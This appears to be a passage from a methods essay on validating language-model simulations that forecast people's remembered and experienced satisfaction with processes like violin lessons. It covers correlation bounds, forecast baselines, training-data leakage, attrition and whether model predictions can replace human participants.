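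A simulation should have to forecast which learners will waver or reach no verdict. Dropping those who waver would make the results look better. Keswani and colleagues trained small models on each participant's choices, and the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable participants than for the most stable.

### What success with one value implies about another

Testing a simulation against memories gives much weaker evidence than it seems to that the simulation also forecasts experience. Researchers may be tempted to rely on this test because a memory rating takes a minute to collect, while moment ratings take five years.

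Suppose the simulation's forecasts correlate 0.8 with learners' remembered value, and remembered value correlates 0.6 with experienced value. The correlation between the forecasts and experienced value can then lie anywhere from 0 to 0.96. The limits are

r_SE = r_SR × r_RE ± √((1 − r_SR²) × (1 − r_RE²))

where S is the simulation's forecast, R is remembered value and E is experienced value. The product is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and the square root is √(0.36 × 0.64), also 0.48. Subtracting gives 0 and adding gives 0.96.

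Both extremes are possible. Suppose a learner's remembered value combines how the lessons felt with something unrelated to it, such as her mood when she answers or the way she tells the story. After putting everything on a common scale, we can write

R = 0.6 × E + 0.8 × M

where M is the unrelated part. A simulation that predicts M perfectly and knows nothing about the lessons correlates 0.8 with memory and 0 with experience. Another simulation could correlate 0.8 with memory because it predicts experience almost perfectly and misses most of M. A test against memory gives the two simulations the same score.

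The middle figure of 0.48 is right if the simulation is connected to experience only through what it captures of memory. Nobody can check that without moment ratings.

The real correlation between memory and experience depends on the study and the question. In the four-week data from Scharbert and colleagues, it was 0.54 when people rated how happy the four weeks had been and 0.71 when they estimated their average response. The table covers a somewhat wider range, 0.4 to 0.8, and keeps the simulation's correlation with memory at 0.8.

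| Correlation of memory with experience | Lowest possible for the simulation | Product | Highest possible for the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | −0.23 | 0.32 | 0.87 |
| 0.54 | −0.07 | 0.43 | 0.94 |
| 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| 0.71 | 0.15 | 0.57 | 0.99 |
| 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.64 | 1.00 |

Forecasting memory more accurately does little to guarantee an accurate forecast of experience. When memory and experience correlate at 0.6, a simulation would need a correlation of more than 0.99 with memory to guarantee even 0.5 with experience. People's own repeated ratings are unlikely to agree that closely. The same reasoning applies to considered verdicts, so researchers have to measure whichever target they claim to forecast successfully.

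### Forecasts the simulation has to beat

The obvious alternative to simulating Ruth is asking her to make the forecast herself. Odermatt and Stutzer provide the best available evidence on how well people forecast their own life satisfaction five years ahead. Between 1991 and 2004, the German survey asked people how satisfied they were with life and then how satisfied they thought they would be in five years. The questions didn't mention any particular event, so they didn't encourage people to dwell on one.

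The researchers compared people's forecasts from the first interview after a major event with their ratings five years later. Each effect in the table is the difference from people's own level more than three years before the event, adjusted for factors such as age and region. A negative error means that people were too pessimistic.

| Event | Effect in the first year | Effect people expected after five years | Effect after five years | Average error |
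|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widowhood | −1.241 | −0.617 | 0.017 | −0.634 |
| Unemployment | −0.818 | −0.375 | −0.161 | −0.214 |
| Disability | −0.648 | −0.491 | −0.291 | −0.200 |
| Marriage | 0.345 | 0.202 | 0.069 | 0.134 |
| Separation | −0.598 | 0.045 | −0.001 | 0.046 |

The errors for widowhood and unemployment are statistically clear, and those for disability and marriage are borderline. People who had separated were about right on average. The error was −0.494 among people who lost their jobs because a plant closed, so a greater tendency for gloomy people to lose their jobs doesn't seem to explain the pessimism of the unemployed.

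Odermatt and Stutzer express the error as a share, α, of the adjustment that people fail to foresee:

forecast = (1 − α) × later satisfaction + α × present satisfaction

An α of 0 means people fully foresee how their feelings will change, and an α of 1 means they expect to keep feeling as they do now. The estimated α was 0.50 for widowhood, 0.33 for unemployment, 0.56 for disability and 0.48 for marriage.

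This gives researchers a second baseline that takes little work to compute. Suppose Ruth loses her job, rates her life 6 and expects to rate it 6.4 in five years. If people in her position fail to anticipate a third of their adjustment, her expected rise of 0.4 is two-thirds of the actual rise, and the corrected forecast is 6.6. A simulation with a two-hour interview in its prompt should do better than this calculation.

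The figures are averages, so they don't show how far off a typical person was. An average error near zero for separation could result from some people being two points too hopeful and others two points too gloomy. The violin study should therefore ask each learner for a forecast before the first lesson and compare that person's error with the simulation's.

Some of the error may also come from the interview. People gave their forecast right after rating their present life, which could have pulled the forecast toward that rating. Someone recently widowed may also feel uncomfortable telling an interviewer that she expects to be happier.

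Friendships need a different baseline. In *Machine learning uncovers the most robust self-report predictors of relationship quality*, Joel, Eastwick, Allison and colleagues (2020) looked for the answers that best predict how good people say their relationship is. They combined 43 studies from 29 laboratories, all of which followed couples over time, and sorted 1,148 differently named measures into 62 groups.

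A later paper by some of the same researchers, *Predicting relationship quality with itself?* (Kim, Joel and colleagues, 2026), gives a reason for caution about such predictors. They gave a wide range of relationship questionnaires to 3,439 people in the United States. One general factor, how people felt about the relationship overall, accounted for most of what the answers had in common. Someone who can't remember how often her partner hugged her last week may infer from her happiness with him that it was often.

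If friendships work the same way, a simulation could correctly predict that Ruth will call the friendship good by reading her answers about trust, closeness and support, which are themselves her opinions of the friendship. A fair baseline is therefore a forecast that repeats her present overall rating. If the simulation can't predict her rating five years later more accurately than that baseline, the other answers in its prompt haven't improved the forecast.

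Simple statistical forecasts can be hard to beat, even with a lot of data. In the Fragile Families Challenge, teams of researchers tried to predict how American children's lives would be going at age 15, using thousands of facts collected since birth. The best entries did only slightly better than a simple regression with a few variables.

### Answers in the training text

A diary page leaked into the prompt is easy to spot, but it is harder to find out what a model was trained on. Published articles report average results from large panels, and some research teams also release participants' answers. A model trained on either can appear to forecast the results of a study that ended years ago.

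The risk is greater for forecasts of averages than for forecasts of individuals. An article may report that widowed people recover within a few years without describing any particular widow. Knowing the article would help a model predict the group's average, but would help it much less in predicting who recovered quickly.

Researchers who use an existing panel can compare the model's accuracy on outcomes from before and after the end of its training. If accuracy falls sharply at that date, the earlier results probably depended on leaked answers, although later years might also be harder to predict for other reasons. A stronger safeguard is to save the forecasts before the events happen, along with the exact model and prompt.

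Because of that safeguard, the model that made the forecasts will be five years old by the time the violin study ends, and few people will care how accurate it was. The researchers could keep the learners' answers unpublished and give newer models the same original prompts. Those models' training data still wouldn't include the answers, but it would cover public events since the first lesson. If a pandemic had closed the music schools in the third year, a newer model's forecasts might account for the closures, which nobody could have foreseen at the first lesson.

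### People who disappear from the study

Even short studies lose many participants. The sessions in Keswani and colleagues' study spanned two weeks at most, yet of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, 404 completed at least three sessions and 132 completed all five. The German survey had satisfaction ratings from 564 people in the first year after widowhood and from 358 after five years.

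Missing data can change the measured forecast error. When Odermatt and Stutzer kept only people with both a forecast and a later rating, the error stayed about the same for widowhood and unemployment but shrank to roughly a third of its size for marriage. Some of newlyweds' apparent overoptimism may therefore have come from comparing different sets of people.

Researchers should keep surveying people who quit a process, so that data are missing only for those who leave the study. Suppose 160 of the 400 learners finish five years and rate the course 8 on average, while the 240 who quit rate it 4. If researchers survey only those who finished, a simulation that predicts 8 for everyone will match the average rating exactly. But the average for all 400 is 5.6, so the prediction is 2.4 points too high.

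Odermatt and Stutzer avoided this kind of selection by keeping unemployed people in the analysis after they found work. If they had kept only those who remained unemployed, the participants would have seemed to be very poor forecasters, because the ones whose hopes came true would have been dropped.

Friendships raise the same difficulty. If researchers require answers from both friends, they will lose many pairs that quarrel and will test the simulation mostly on friendships that survived. Ruth's easy friendship would drop out of the study in the year that most changed how she remembers it. Researchers should keep collecting her answers even if her friend stops responding.

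When researchers can't reach some people, they can at least show how much the missing ratings might matter. If 320 of the 400 learners give an average rating of 6 and 80 never reply, the average for everyone lies between 4.8 (if the missing ratings are all 0) and 6.8 (if they are all 10). Forecasts of 5 and 6.5 both fall inside that range, so researchers can't tell for certain which is closer to the truth without an assumption about the people who didn't reply.

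### One year in place of five

To avoid waiting five years for a result, researchers may test only the first year and use that result in place of the later ones. A result used in this way is a surrogate outcome. The table of life events shows how badly a surrogate can fail. In the first year, widowhood lowers satisfaction the most, nearly twice as much as disability does. After five years, the effect of widowhood has gone, while disability has the largest negative effect of the five events.

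A simulation could forecast every first-year effect correctly but, by assuming those effects would continue unchanged, lead a health service to expect the greatest lasting harm where there is none. The same assumption would miss the later improvement in Ruth's ratings of her violin course, which average −1 in the first year and 4 in the fifth.

The formula for memory and experience also applies here. If forecasts correlate 0.8 with first-year ratings, and first-year ratings correlate 0.6 with fifth-year ratings, the correlation between forecasts and fifth-year ratings can again be anywhere from 0 to 0.96.

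Early results are still useful for rejecting a forecast, and researchers can publish results year by year, as long as they describe each as a result for that year.

Validation should separate mistakes about circumstances from mistakes about feelings. A forecast for the fifth year might fail because the simulation expected Ruth to keep playing and she quit, or because she kept playing and enjoyed it less than expected. Odermatt and Stutzer made a similar separation by looking at people who were still widowed or disabled after five years. Their errors were about the same size as those of the whole group, so unexpectedly finding a new partner or recovering can't explain the whole error. At least part of it came from people failing to foresee how much they would get used to their situation.

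### When a model supplies the moment ratings

Moment ratings are hard to collect, but a language model can estimate thousands of them from a diary or a recorded conversation. *Modelling retrospective evaluation of situational interdependence in conversations* (Uno, 2024), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, shows what can go wrong when those estimates are treated as the truth.

Uno examined whether the peak-end rule applies to how people judge a conversation. The data contained recorded conversations between two people and questionnaires they filled in afterwards about how far they depended on each other, including whether their interests conflicted and who had more power. Nobody had answered these questions during the conversation, so a language model estimated an answer for each thing a speaker said.

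The thesis found no sign of the peak-end rule or of a more complicated pattern, although both models predicted people's later answers better than the average of the estimates did. Uno suggests that inaccurate estimates may largely explain the null result. We therefore can't tell from the experiment whether people ignored the peaks or whether the language model put the peaks in the wrong places.

The greater danger in validating a forecast is a false success. Suppose a model estimates from Ruth's diary how each practice session felt, and a simulation built on the same model forecasts how each would feel. Both may rate a session as miserable because the diary mentions a snapped string. If the two sets of ratings are identical, they correlate perfectly with each other, even if both correlate only 0.3 with the ratings Ruth would have given.

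Researchers who want to use estimated ratings should first collect real ratings from some of the same hours and show how closely the two agree. They should do this separately for each kind of process, since a model that accurately estimates ratings of violin lessons from diary entries may still be inaccurate for hospital visits.

### Replacing some of the people

Model answers can also save effort without being treated as human answers. Researchers can collect a smaller number of real answers, use them to correct the model's errors, and use the model's predictions for everyone else to make the estimate more precise. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, call a simulation statistically substitutable if it allows a study with fewer human answers to be at least as precise as the full study and still give a valid result.

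Suppose researchers want the average remembered value of the violin among adult beginners. They have ratings Y from n learners and predictions Ŷ for those learners and for N others. Their estimate is

average of λŶ over the N others + average of (Y − λŶ) over the n learners

The second part corrects the predictions. If the simulation rates everyone two points too high, that error appears in both parts and cancels out. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the predictions get. At 0, the estimate is the average of the human ratings.

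The correction removes a shared error, but the predictions make the estimate more precise only if they show who will rate the course higher and who lower. If ρ is the correlation between people's ratings and the simulation's predictions, the largest possible reduction in variance, the usual measure of statistical noise, is

ρ² / (1 + n/N)

Shuffling the simulated ratings among the learners would leave their average unchanged, but ρ would fall to about zero and the saving would disappear.

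Wang and colleagues tested digital twins of 2,058 people in the United States who had each answered more than 500 questions. They looked at 12 psychological effects by comparing people who saw different versions of a task. For such comparisons, ρ has to measure differences among people who saw the same version, because otherwise the effect itself would inflate it.

In a test of framing, where people respond differently to two descriptions of the same choice, the twins showed an effect similar to the people's (0.94 standard deviations, compared with 0.76). But among people who saw the same description, the correlation between their answers and their twins' was 0.003, so the twins gave almost no information about who would answer higher or lower.

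The median of the 12 correlations was 0.03. The highest was 0.26, for a task in which the twins' average effect was in the wrong direction. Even that correlation would have helped only as much as adding about 7 percent more participants.

To replace a tenth of a study's participants, a simulation needs a ρ² above 0.1, or a correlation of at least about 0.32. The researchers ran 500 trials for each effect, each time hiding a tenth of the full study's human answers. The twins did not make up for the loss in any of them.

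Those twins used an older model, and many of the tasks had little to do with the information the twins had about people. Wang and colleagues therefore tested six models on a more favorable subject, how Democrats and Republicans think the other party sees them. The twins' prompts included each person's party. GPT-5.4 had the highest average correlation, 0.22, and the largest reduction in variance was 6.9 percent. Longer descriptions of people helped some models and hurt others.

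Human answers corrected the averages much better. With 500 of them, GPT-5.4's average distance from the original survey's results fell from 26.5 points to 3.7. But the corrected predictions were for a different group of people, who had never answered those questions, so matching the original survey closely doesn't prove that the predictions were right for them. A correction based on violin learners in Germany might likewise fail for learners in Japan.

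Suppose a researcher plans to follow 1,000 beginners for five years and wants to use predictions to reduce that number. If she has unlimited predictions for other beginners and knows the correlation ρ between predictions and ratings, she still needs 1 − ρ² of her original sample. With a correlation of 0.20, the average across the 19 studies by Peng and colleagues, she could follow 960 people. With 0.59, the best figure from the German panel twins, she could follow about 650. But that figure came from predicting answers given at the same time, so she shouldn't rely on it for feelings five years away.

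The savings would apply to an average over many learners, which is of limited use to Ruth. If learners' ratings typically differ from the average by 1.5 points, a forecast for one learner would typically miss by 1.2 points, even with a correlation of 0.59.
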